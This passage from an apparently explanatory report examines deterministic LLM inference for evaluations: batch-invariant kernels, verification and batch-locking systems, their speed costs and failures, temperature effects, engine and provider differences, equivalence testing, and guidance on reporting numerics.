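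LayerCast lets the order of addition vary but makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of problems got different answers across batch sizes and GPU setups. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that higher precision offers no theoretical guarantee, so an evaluator can't count on replaying a particular answer exactly. However, smaller rounding errors also reduce the differences between types of GPU, which fixed-order kernels do not address.

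### Checking tokens and redoing the wrong ones

LLM-42, the system built by Gond and colleagues, relies on the fact that numeric noise rarely changes the next token. It generates text with fast, ordinary kernels and checks the result afterwards. The check is deterministic because most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, and the check always has the same shape. The process has five steps:

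1. **Read the prompt separately.** The server doesn't mix the prompt with other users' prompts, so the first token is deterministic.
2. **Generate a window of tokens.** The server produces the next 32 or 64 tokens in ordinary batches with other requests.
3. **Run the window through the model again.** This takes a single pass of fixed size, with dummy tokens filling any gap at the end of an answer.
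4. **Compare.** The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and discards the rest.
5. **Replace the stored results.** The server overwrites the intermediate results from step 2 with those from step 3, so that their rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The main design choice is the window size. When a token fails the check, the server has to redo everything after it, which added 46% to the tokens it generated with 256-token windows but only 7% with 32-token windows. Small checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks small windows from several requests in one pass.

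### Fixing the shape of the batch

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) also uses ordinary kernels but keeps the shape of every batch constant. In the main version, BlockLock-Rows, the server always processes the same number of requests together and pads each prompt to a standard width, such as 192 tokens. The protected request stays in the same row. The other requests can change freely because their content doesn't affect the order of addition.

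A second version, BlockLock-Pack, lays the prompts end to end in one block with the protected prompt last, and uses filler tokens to offset any change in the length of the others. It generates an answer only for the protected prompt, so it suits an auditor who wants to reproduce one output better than an evaluator who needs answers to a whole benchmark.

Qi and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on three types of GPU. They ran each request ten times, batched with different requests, and both deterministic versions produced the same tokens and the same top 20 logits every time. With ordinary batching, only 53% of pairs of runs produced the same text.

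They first had to turn off the H100's default attention routine, from Nvidia's cuDNN library, because it produced different texts from the same prompt even when the prompt ran alone. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, a single BF16 rounding step, and the top two tokens swapped places. This is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a forward pass repeats exactly when the batch is the same. Evaluators therefore can't assume that sending prompts one at a time will give repeatable outputs.

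BlockLock's guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size and width. A request may get different logits in a batch of eight than in a batch of four, which batch-invariant kernels are designed to prevent. Qi and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, though they expect seeded sampling to work if each request has its own random generator.

### What each method costs

The published slowdowns come from different models, chips and workloads. The table gives them all as extra time compared with ordinary inference. For Gond and colleagues' offline tests, this meant converting a throughput loss of 24% to 36%.

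| Method | Measured by | Extra time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 62% | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens |
| SGLang deterministic mode, two faster attention backends | LMSYS | 24–46% | Qwen3-8B on an H200, 256 requests, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each way |
| SGLang deterministic mode, Triton attention backend | LMSYS | 45–55% | Same |
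| SGLang deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 32–56% | Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, 4,096 requests |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Qi and colleagues | 127–138% | Qwen3-8B and 14B, four requests at a time, 64 tokens each |
| BlockLock-Rows in vLLM | Qi and colleagues | 5.4–6.9% | Same |
| BlockLock-Rows in PyTorch | Qi and colleagues | 0.5–0.8% | Same |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests deterministic | Gond and colleagues | 3% (median response) | Llama 3.1 8B, 12 requests per second |
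| Full FP32 instead of BF16 | Yuan and colleagues | about 100% | General estimate |

Small batches probably explain part of the high figure for vLLM's deterministic mode. Thinking Machines Lab noted that its matrix kernel loses the most speed at very small batch sizes, and Qi and colleagues ran only four requests at a time. SGLang's deterministic mode also slowed down more with fewer requests. It took more than twice as long as normal with 11 simultaneous requests, but only 32% to 56% longer when Gond and colleagues gave it thousands of requests. An evaluator who runs hundreds of prompts at once should therefore expect a smaller slowdown than the table's vLLM figure.

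Qin and colleagues found SGLang's deterministic mode faster than vLLM's on an H200, and attribute this partly to its faster matrix kernels. They also report that DeepSeek-V4 uses two attention kernels that spread the work over different numbers of cores but add in the same order. So a fixed order of addition doesn't always require idle cores, and the slowdown could shrink as engineers write better kernels.

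BlockLock's low overhead depends on prompts of similar length, because padding wastes computation. In a group of four requests from a code-editing workload, BlockLock-Rows took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens, it took 9% to 12% longer. The timings also exclude the time requests spend waiting for a batch to fill. Neither problem matters much to evaluators who have all their prompts ready and can sort them by length.

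If determinism slows inference, an evaluator with a fixed computing budget can do fewer runs. Showing that a harmful answer occurs less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without one. With a 35% slowdown, the same budget allows about 22,200 runs, which could only show a rate below 1 in 7,400. With a 130% slowdown, it allows about 13,000, which could only show a rate below 1 in 4,300. Determinism doesn't improve this kind of measurement, so the evaluator would do better to leave it off.

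### Where the deterministic modes fail

In September 2026, Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in BF16 on an H200 and compared complete sets of logits bit by bit. There were four tests:

- **Batch:** the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes and orders.
- **Chunks:** the same prompt read in one pass and in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
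- **Read or generated:** logits from generating an answer token by token, compared with logits from reading the finished answer in a separate engine.
- **Cache:** the same prompt with and without stored results from an earlier request that began the same way.

The table shows how many comparisons matched. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

| Model | Mode | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Read or generated (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
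|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM default | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
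| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison on Llama, but all four deterministic setups had mismatches in every test on Gemma. When the engine processed Gemma's prompt in chunks, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in 0 of 90 comparisons, no better than its default mode.

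The cause is partly Gemma's design, in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In both engines, the length of the longest sequence in the batch determines whether the FA3 kernels apply the window. This also affects how they divide the work, so one user's long prompt can change the rounding in another user's answer. In vLLM's Triton kernels, how the engine divides the prompt determines which blocks of ignored tokens the kernel processes. Processing such a block can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, which changes later rounding.

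SGLang's Triton kernels have a different problem, which also affects Llama. They use one algorithm to read text and another to generate it, so the two almost never give matching results. This can matter when a busy server runs short of memory, deletes a request's stored results and later recomputes them by rereading the text.

These mismatch counts greatly overstate how often users would notice a difference, because Qin and colleagues used random tokens as prompts and chose lengths near the points where kernels change their behavior. Differences in logits also rarely change the chosen token, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode changed none of the texts in Kadadekar's rerun. Qin and colleagues say a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the intended use.

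They also had a reason to look for weaknesses, since they were presenting their own engine, Vosti. Vosti fixes its kernels when it loads the model and has machine-checked proofs that batching, chunking and caching don't change the logits. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The proofs assume that the compiler and GPU behave as expected, and Vosti works only on a single GPU.

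Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, with four requests at a time and up to 16,000 tokens of earlier text, but processed prompts more slowly. In a simulation of four users each having a six-turn conversation, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### How to test a deterministic mode

A setting called "deterministic" or "batch-invariant" is named for what its developers intended, and they can test only some combinations of model, chip and software. For example, when LMSYS tested SGLang's mode on Qwen3-8B, all 50 trials of each test gave identical outputs, with the Triton kernels as well as the others. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' results because LMSYS used a different model, compared outputs rather than logits, and did not compare reading with generating.

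Changing the chip can also cause failures. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, by the developer monishver11, describes an automated vLLM test that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chip but passed on other hardware, although batch invariance was on. The test compared ordinary generation with speculative decoding, where the model checks several drafted tokens at once. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation limited batch invariance to newer Nvidia chips such as the H100, while the current page also covers older ones and some from AMD and Intel. The open tasks in vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* include validating more models, for which help is requested, and supporting speculative decoding, which is marked "might be hard".

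Evaluators can test their own setup in about the same way as Qin and colleagues:

1. **Repeat one prompt alone.** If the logits differ, a kernel is nondeterministic even with a fixed batch, like the cuDNN routine on the H100.
2. **Change what a busy server would change.** This means the batch size, the order of requests, the chunk size, the contents of the cache, and whether the engine reads or generates a passage. The engine's logs should confirm that it really used the cache.
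3. **Compare logits bit by bit.** Two runs can produce the same text by luck, while different logits show at once that the arithmetic changed.
4. **Run the same tests in default mode.** If the default mode also passes, the test is too easy. In one of LMSYS's tests, with a shared opening of 4,097 tokens, SGLang's default mode with FA3 gave the same output in all 50 trials, so the deterministic mode's pass there means little.

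The prompts should include some from the actual evaluation and some with lengths just above and below the engine's chunk sizes. If 296 independent comparisons all match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate for similar cases is below about 1%. Comparisons that share prompts aren't independent, so the limit is higher for them. The evaluator also has to repeat the tests after updating the engine or changing the chip or model.

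### Other chips, new versions and closed services

None of the four methods guarantees that two different types of GPU will give the same bits. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition on one chip, but another chip may have low-level instructions that add in a different order. Qin and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, compiler, kernel settings and number format from Vosti's guarantee, and Qi and colleagues exclude changes in the type or number of GPUs.

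One partial exception is *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which reports recomputing outputs bit for bit on a different Nvidia GPU by emulating the original in software. The original server can run at full speed. An auditor could use this method to check a past output on other hardware, but only if whoever ran the server provides enough information about how it processed the request.

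Support is also more limited for large models. At its release, SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs, but larger setups needed further changes. It also did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized sub-networks. BlockLock and Vosti don't cover these models either. They can be run deterministically, since Thinking Machines Lab got its 1,000 identical answers from one with 235 billion parameters, and Gond and colleagues checked LLM-42 on a smaller one.

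An evaluator cannot make a closed commercial service bitwise deterministic, because the provider chooses the chips, kernels and batch sizes and can change them at any time. Only the provider can make the logits repeat, whatever temperature and seed the evaluator sets, so the evaluator depends on the provider finding this worthwhile.

### Paying only for the requests that need it

Gond and colleagues argue that current deterministic modes are a poor choice for providers because they slow down every request, even though most users don't benefit from determinism. All requests in a batch go through the same kernels, so one request that needs determinism slows down the others.

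LLM-42 lets users choose determinism for each request. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests to Llama 3.1 8B, only one of which needed a deterministic answer, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode. LLM-42 generated 911 because it checked only the request that needed determinism.

The gap grows when a server is busy, because slower processing makes requests queue. At 18 requests per second, SGLang's median response time was 2.8 seconds in normal mode and 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode. Selective determinism is therefore much more realistic for a commercial provider, which could offer it to evaluators without slowing down other customers.

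The argument is less relevant to evaluators with their own servers, since all their requests may need determinism. Even then, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other. One drawback of its current version, which the 11-request test doesn't show, is that each determinism check briefly pauses all requests on the server, including those that don't require it.

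LLM-42 also can't reuse stored results from earlier turns of a conversation, which is a serious limitation for testing agents. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its transcript, a server that reuses stored results processes each token about once, or 50,000 in total. Without them, it reprocesses the whole transcript at every step, for a total of 1,275,000 tokens.

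## Does a deterministic evaluation still measure the model that users get?

Deterministic modes slow inference down, so providers have little reason to use them for ordinary requests. An evaluator who turns one on gets a score that repeats exactly, but from a server that works differently from the one users reach. The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. A deterministic mode changes the computation that turns a prompt into an answer.
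2. Changing the computation can change the model's behavior.
3. Users get the model without the deterministic mode.
4. Therefore, the score describes a different system from the one people use.

The premises are usually true, but they leave out how much a deterministic mode changes the model's behavior. The argument applies equally to a mode that alters one answer in a thousand and to one that makes a model fail a third of the tasks it normally solves. The served path's rounding also varies with the server's load. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the difference between a deterministic mode and the served path is larger than the served path's own variation.

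### What a deterministic mode changes

Batch-invariant kernels change only the order of addition, so they should move the logits about as far as a change in batch size does. That effect is usually small. Kadadekar found that batching changed roughly one in 600 safety labels in small models, after removing scoring errors. BlockLock and LLM-42 should stay even closer to the model users get, because they keep the ordinary kernels. For sampled answers, the δ√L/2 bound on the change in an outcome's probability also applies here, but it is too loose to be reassuring for long answers in BF16. Published tests of deterministic kernels have mostly measured speed and repeatability, so there is little direct evidence on whether scores change when evaluators use them.

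Computing in FP32 also changes the number format. In Yuan and colleagues' AIME'24 runs on A100 GPUs, the Qwen-based reasoning model's FP32 score fell within the range of its BF16 scores. These runs give no sign that higher precision makes the model better or worse, though 30 problems are too few to reveal a small difference.

Some deterministic setups also lack speed-ups such as speculative decoding or the reuse of stored results. In principle, these features affect only rounding, but they can change answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) traces part of the disagreement between inference engines to the reuse of stored results and to CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations.

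The evaluator's chips may also differ from the provider's. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services that host OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. It rated how closely each service's token probabilities matched those of a reference service, with 100 as a perfect match. The 13 services that used BF16 averaged 99.7, even though they included Cerebras and Groq, which run models on specialized chips instead of GPUs. Hardware alone therefore seems to have had little effect.

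Temperature is different, because evaluators who want repeatable results often set it to 0 while most users get sampled answers.

### The effect of temperature 0

Bjarnason and colleagues ran their coding agents at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developer recommends. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that five combinations solved, as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs.

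| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at temperature 0 | Solved at recommended temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 63.5 ± 1.1 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |

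DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. With ten runs on each side, the standard error of the 11-point gap is about 0.45 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of temperature can reverse a conclusion. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, its solve rate was 3.1 points lower than the original model's, so an evaluator would conclude that the extra training had done harm. At the recommended temperatures, its solve rate was 10.5 points higher.

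Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems, but they didn't test why. A greedy agent may get stuck more easily, because its most likely next step after a failed command may be to try nearly the same command again, and only a random draw would break the loop. Devstral-2 may have been unaffected because its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy. The experiment tested each model at only two settings, so it can't separate a model's sensitivity to temperature from the size of the temperature change.

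The number of attempts also matters. At temperature 1 with R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A developer who can rerun the agent and recognize a working fix gets a success rate closer to 52.9%, while a company that needs the same task to succeed every time gets one closer to 15.5%.

These gaps are a strong reason not to evaluate at temperature 0 when users get sampled answers, but they don't count against bitwise determinism, because seeded sampling works at any temperature. An evaluator could run DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 with ten seeds and deterministic kernels, measure the higher success rate, and still regenerate the model's outputs in all ten runs.

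### Four claims against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case against deterministic inference. They argue that it hides most of what a model can do, both good and bad, because it reduces a distribution of possible answers to one. They support four claims with experiments comparing a single greedy answer with several sampled ones.

| Claim about deterministic inference | Test | What they compare with one greedy answer | Example result |
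|---|---|---|---|
| It rewards memorizing benchmarks | Four language-understanding tasks, with original and reworded questions | Majority vote of 10 samples | On reworded questions, Claude keeps 85–91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79–82% with greedy decoding |
| It hides abilities | Summaries that must follow rules on length, content and style | Best of 8 samples | LLaMA-3 succeeds on 64% of summaries, against 48% with greedy decoding |
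| It hides alternative lines of reasoning | Math word problems and yes/no questions | Any of 16 samples is correct | LLaMA-3.1-8B solves 73%, against 62% |
| It makes models look safer than they are | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Any of 8 samples is harmful | LLaMA-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to 32% of prompts, against 6% |

The memorization claim draws on the history of GLUE, a benchmark that gave each model a single score. Models reached the estimated human level within about two years, and researchers then found that many relied on superficial patterns in the questions. Joshi and colleagues fear that one fixed answer per prompt will encourage the same kind of overfitting. But sampling ten answers to the same public questions wouldn't prevent a developer from training on them. New or reworded questions would help, and evaluators can use them with any decoding method.

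Their safety argument is stronger because it follows from simple probability. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability q, then k independent samples include at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a user who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful one. If the greedy answer is harmless, a greedy test gives a risk of zero, however many times users press "regenerate". In one example, the greedy answer to a jailbreak prompt is harmless, but 3 of the 16 answers shown for that prompt are harmful.

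The experimental evidence is much weaker than this argument, partly because the experiments mix the effect of sampling with the effect of having more attempts. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which greedy decoding picks the wrong label but a random sample is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time, so sampling accounts for 60 points of the improvement and voting for the other 13. If a sample is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 27%.

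The reasoning test is especially lenient because it counts a question as solved if any of 16 answers is correct. On a yes/no question, 16 random guesses would pass more than 99.99% of the time. In the summary test, the method picks the best of eight samples using the same scores that later decide whether the summary succeeded, and one of those scores relies on a reference summary, which real users don't have.

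The safety figures have a similar problem. If LLaMA-3.1-8B gives at least one harmful answer in eight samples for 32% of prompts, the rate for a single sample could be from about 5% to 32%, depending on how the risk is spread across prompts. The greedy rate was 6%, so the figures show that eight attempts are riskier than one, but not that a sampled answer is riskier than a greedy one.

It is also unclear how much of the data is real. The caption for the reasoning results describes the values as "simulated", the one for the safety results refers to "our simulations", and another figure is marked as a placeholder. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs are much better evidence that greedy decoding can understate a model's ability.

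None of these experiments tests bitwise determinism, because every "deterministic" result comes from greedy decoding. An evaluator who samples with many seeds would see harmful answers about as often with deterministic kernels as with ordinary ones. Joshi and colleagues recommend fixed random seeds for evaluations and accept exact repetition for regression tests and forensic analysis.

Their warning still applies to evaluators who take determinism to mean one answer per prompt. Sampling with a single fixed seed can miss rare behavior just as greedy decoding can. Measuring the spread of outputs requires many seeds, whatever kernels the engine uses.

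### Engines, number formats and provider limits

Some differences between evaluated and served models have nothing to do with determinism, and they can be much larger than numeric noise. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in five inference engines, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, GPU type, FP16 format and prompts the same, and ran each combination with 12 seeds, using greedy decoding and processing one request at a time.

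The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on the math benchmark GSM8K:

| Engine | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 |
| vLLM | 78.32 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 |
| SGLang | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 |
| Ollama | 61.87 |

Each engine gave exactly the same score in all 12 of its runs. An evaluator who used transformers would therefore get a repeatable score that was 16.6 points too high for Ollama users. Repeatability doesn't show that a score applies to a different setup.

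This gap is too large to come from chance differences in rounding. Ollama's answer differed from the reference on 27% of the 1,319 questions, which gives the score difference a standard error of at most √(0.27/1319), or about 1.4 percentage points. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines partly to default settings, such as how an engine adjusts the logits before it picks a token, and partly to numerical drift from speed-ups and custom kernels. Users can correct the defaults once they know about them.

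Many of the other gaps are small. For Qwen3 30B on GSM8K, the best and worst engines were 0.09 points apart. Some of the larger gaps may be noise from short tests. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 38.9% in llama.cpp and 34.8% in SGLang, a difference of eight questions. If 10% of the answers flipped between correct and wrong, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the gap would be less than two standard errors.

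The engine rarely changed the order of the models, but DeepSeek R1 Distill's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points across engines. A developer who tests refusals in one engine and releases the model in another could therefore miss a real change, even if both engines are deterministic.

Quantization is another common difference. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, six services ran gpt-oss-120B in FP8, an 8-bit format, or sold it as a faster "Turbo" version. They scored 5.5 points lower on the math test MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 than the services that used BF16. Their similarity to the reference averaged 92.1, versus 99.7 for the BF16 group. Other differences between the companies could have contributed to these gaps. The figures also need some caution because Gao and colleagues give the largest AIME gap between services as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5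 in another.

Providers also set limits on requests. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested the same FP8 model through two providers on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. The model scored 26.12 out of 100 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. They later found that DeepInfra accepted only four images per request, although the test could require 13. CoreWeave cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising a maximum of 262,144.

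They ran each provider only once and don't establish how much of the 36-point gap these limits explain. They work for an AI company, Iterate.ai, and outsiders can't check the scores because the questions are private. But the limits still show how an evaluator can mistake a provider's refusal for a model's failure.

Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that a score describes the whole combination of weights, provider, number format, reasoning setting, limits, tools, output rules and test software. By that standard, almost every evaluation, deterministic or not, measures a different system from the one that some users get. The standard is sensible for labeling scores, but it treats a change in rounding the same as a four-image limit. An evaluator with a limited budget should check the engine, number format and limits before worrying about the order of floating-point addition.

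### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to serve users in the same deterministic mode the evaluator tested. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could do this if it accepts slower answers and uses the same chips, engine and number format as the evaluation. This is less realistic for a large commercial provider, although selective determinism, as in LLM-42, would make it more practical.

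Evaluators can instead test the served path by sending requests through the same interface as users, with the same temperature and limits. This captures faults that a separate test server would miss, such as the sampling bug in Anthropic's service. Outsiders have no other option for closed models. But evaluators cannot replay a test exactly, and the provider may change something during it.

Before the test, Stenstrom and colleagues also send the provider trial requests to check whether it accepts 13 images, can choose among 25 tools and can produce long answers. These trials don't involve the correct answers, so they can't be used to pick a provider that happens to score well.

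The third remedy is to run the same questions in both modes and measure the difference. If the difference is small enough, the evaluator can use the deterministic mode for replay and debugging and still claim that the scores from that mode describe the served model.

### How to compare the two modes

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 questions in both modes and 5% of them, or 100, flip between correct and wrong. For each question, the difference between the modes is +1, −1 or 0. If the flips are roughly balanced, the variance of this difference is about equal to the flip rate f, so the standard error of the difference in scores is

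√(f/N) = √(0.05/2000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about one point on each side of the measured difference. It is this narrow because the evaluator uses the same questions in both modes. If the evaluator instead used a different set of 2,000 questions for each mode and the model scored about 70%, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 2000), or 1.45 points. Matching the precision of the paired design would then take more than eight times as many questions.

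A small test can miss a large difference between two modes, so a result of "no significant difference" does not prove that they are the same, although evaluators often treat it as proof. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the deterministic mode gets eight wrong that the other mode gets right, and two right that the other gets wrong. Its score is six points lower, yet a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

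Conversely, on a test with 100,000 questions and the same 5% flip rate, a difference of 0.2 points would be clearly statistically significant but would rarely matter.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way around. It assumes that the modes differ by an important amount and asks whether the data can rule that out. It has four steps:

1. **Choose a margin before the test.** This is the largest difference that wouldn't change the evaluator's decision, for example one percentage point.
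2. **Run the same questions in both modes.** Apart from the deterministic mode, the settings should be those that users get.
3. **Calculate a 90% confidence interval.** This is the measured difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. It amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.
4. **Check the interval against the margin.** The modes count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside it.

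In the 2,000-question example, the interval is the measured difference ± 0.82 points. To pass with a one-point margin, the measured difference must be smaller than 0.18 points, or a net change of at most three questions. Two modes with no true difference would pass only about 28% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the number of questions, assuming a 5% flip rate and a one-point margin.

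| Questions | Standard error (points) | Largest measured difference that passes (points) | Chance of passing if there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | None | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 28% |
| 4,300 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 99% |

A failed equivalence test doesn't prove that the modes differ, since the test may have used too few questions. With a two-point margin, 2,000 questions would be enough for identical modes to pass about 98% of the time.

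The margin should be smaller for rare, serious outcomes. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a margin of one percentage point would allow a mode that doubles or eliminates that rate. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points and a flip rate of 0.5%, the evaluator would need about 10,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing if both modes have the same true rate of harmful answers.

Sampling adds flips because the two modes may draw different tokens even if their probabilities match. If the average variance of a single answer is 0.06, two independent answers disagree on 12% of questions, and the standard error for 2,000 questions rises to 0.77 points. If both modes use the same seeds, their answers stay identical until rounding changes a token, which should reduce flips. For a hosted model, this only works if the provider accepts seeds. Otherwise, the evaluator can average several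 runs per question.

Running the default mode twice, under different server loads, also helps. If 5% of answers flip between the deterministic and default modes, but 5% also flip between the two default runs, the deterministic mode hasn't added any visible disagreement. The evaluator still needs the equivalence test, because flips between the modes might favor one direction even when there are no more of them than usual.

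Passing the equivalence test on short questions doesn't establish equivalence for coding agents, whose transcripts are much longer. If 15% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified flipped between pass and fail when the mode changed, the standard error of the score difference would be 1.7 points. The margin would then have to be about five points for two equally accurate modes to have an 80% chance of passing. An evaluator who wants a narrower margin would have to run each task several times in both modes.

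## What should an evaluation report say about numerics?

An evaluator who reports that a model complied with 2% of harmful requests may have sent each request once at temperature 0, or ten times at the temperature users get. The server may have used 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. A second run might give 2% again, or 3%. Readers can't work out any of this from the score, so the evaluator has to report it. Official bodies have begun to ask for some of these details in their guidance, mostly in general terms.

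### Official guidance

The most specific guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It warns that "variance in outputs persists even at temperature zero" and cites batching by the provider as one cause. It recommends that evaluators justify their choice of temperature, run several trials per question, name the provider and "any known serving details", keep full logs, and publish standard errors or confidence intervals.

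The Network does not ask for deterministic inference or for evaluators to separate numeric noise from sampling noise. The word "known" weakens the request, because evaluators have nothing to report if the provider discloses nothing. The guidance also excludes refusal tests, where a single changed label can matter most.

This section builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. A second NIST announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analyzing benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The report it introduces uses a statistical model to split the variance in 22 commercial models' scores into parts. Because NIST reached these models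 through commercial interfaces, it could not have separated the variance caused by rounding from the variance caused by random draws.

The EU has the strongest wording. Its code for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, according to a footnote in the Network's guidance. The footnote doesn't define reproducibility, which could mean bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility or stable meaning. Distributional reproducibility is the most practical reading for results that outsiders are supposed to check, since they may have different GPUs.

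Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognize that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods. Deterministic inference arguably now counts as state of the art, since vLLM and SGLang offer it, but that is a weak reason to require it in tests of how often a model does something harmful, because slower inference means fewer runs and a less precise estimate.

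In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks for the model version, temperature and prompts, and for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This interval covers the choice of questions and, because it comes from a single run, the randomness in each answer. It doesn't cover a shift across the whole test caused by the server's configuration. Evaluators could mean different things by the same interval, so they should state which sources of error it includes.

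### What developers disclose

Developers often leave out the details this guidance calls for. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, Chlebus (2026) counted the benchmarks in seven model releases, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, for a total of 218. He says developers rarely share the prompts, configurations and inference settings behind such results. His talk also promoted a tool for running benchmarks, so he had a reason to emphasize the problem.

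Many research papers also fail to name the inference engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that used locally run language models. Only about 36% of the papers without code named the engine.

Reports on dangerous capabilities sometimes disclose repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reporting of eight developers and mentions "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt becomes a 67% chance of solving the task. With greedy decoding on a bitwise-deterministic engine, all five attempts would be identical, so pass@5 would equal the result of one attempt. A pass@5 score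 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the temperature and explains how it chose the seeds.

A useful disclosure can be short. The model developer Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* states that its evaluations use temperature 0.6 and no fixed seed, so each attempt is a separate sample. It also states that the scorer always gives the same verdict on the same text, so readers know that differences between attempts come from the model or its server.

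### A four-part record

Verma proposes a much fuller record, which divides an evaluation into four stages:

1. **Identity:** the exact version of the weights, tokenizer, chat template and test questions.
2. **Execution:** the hardware, software and settings that produced the answers.
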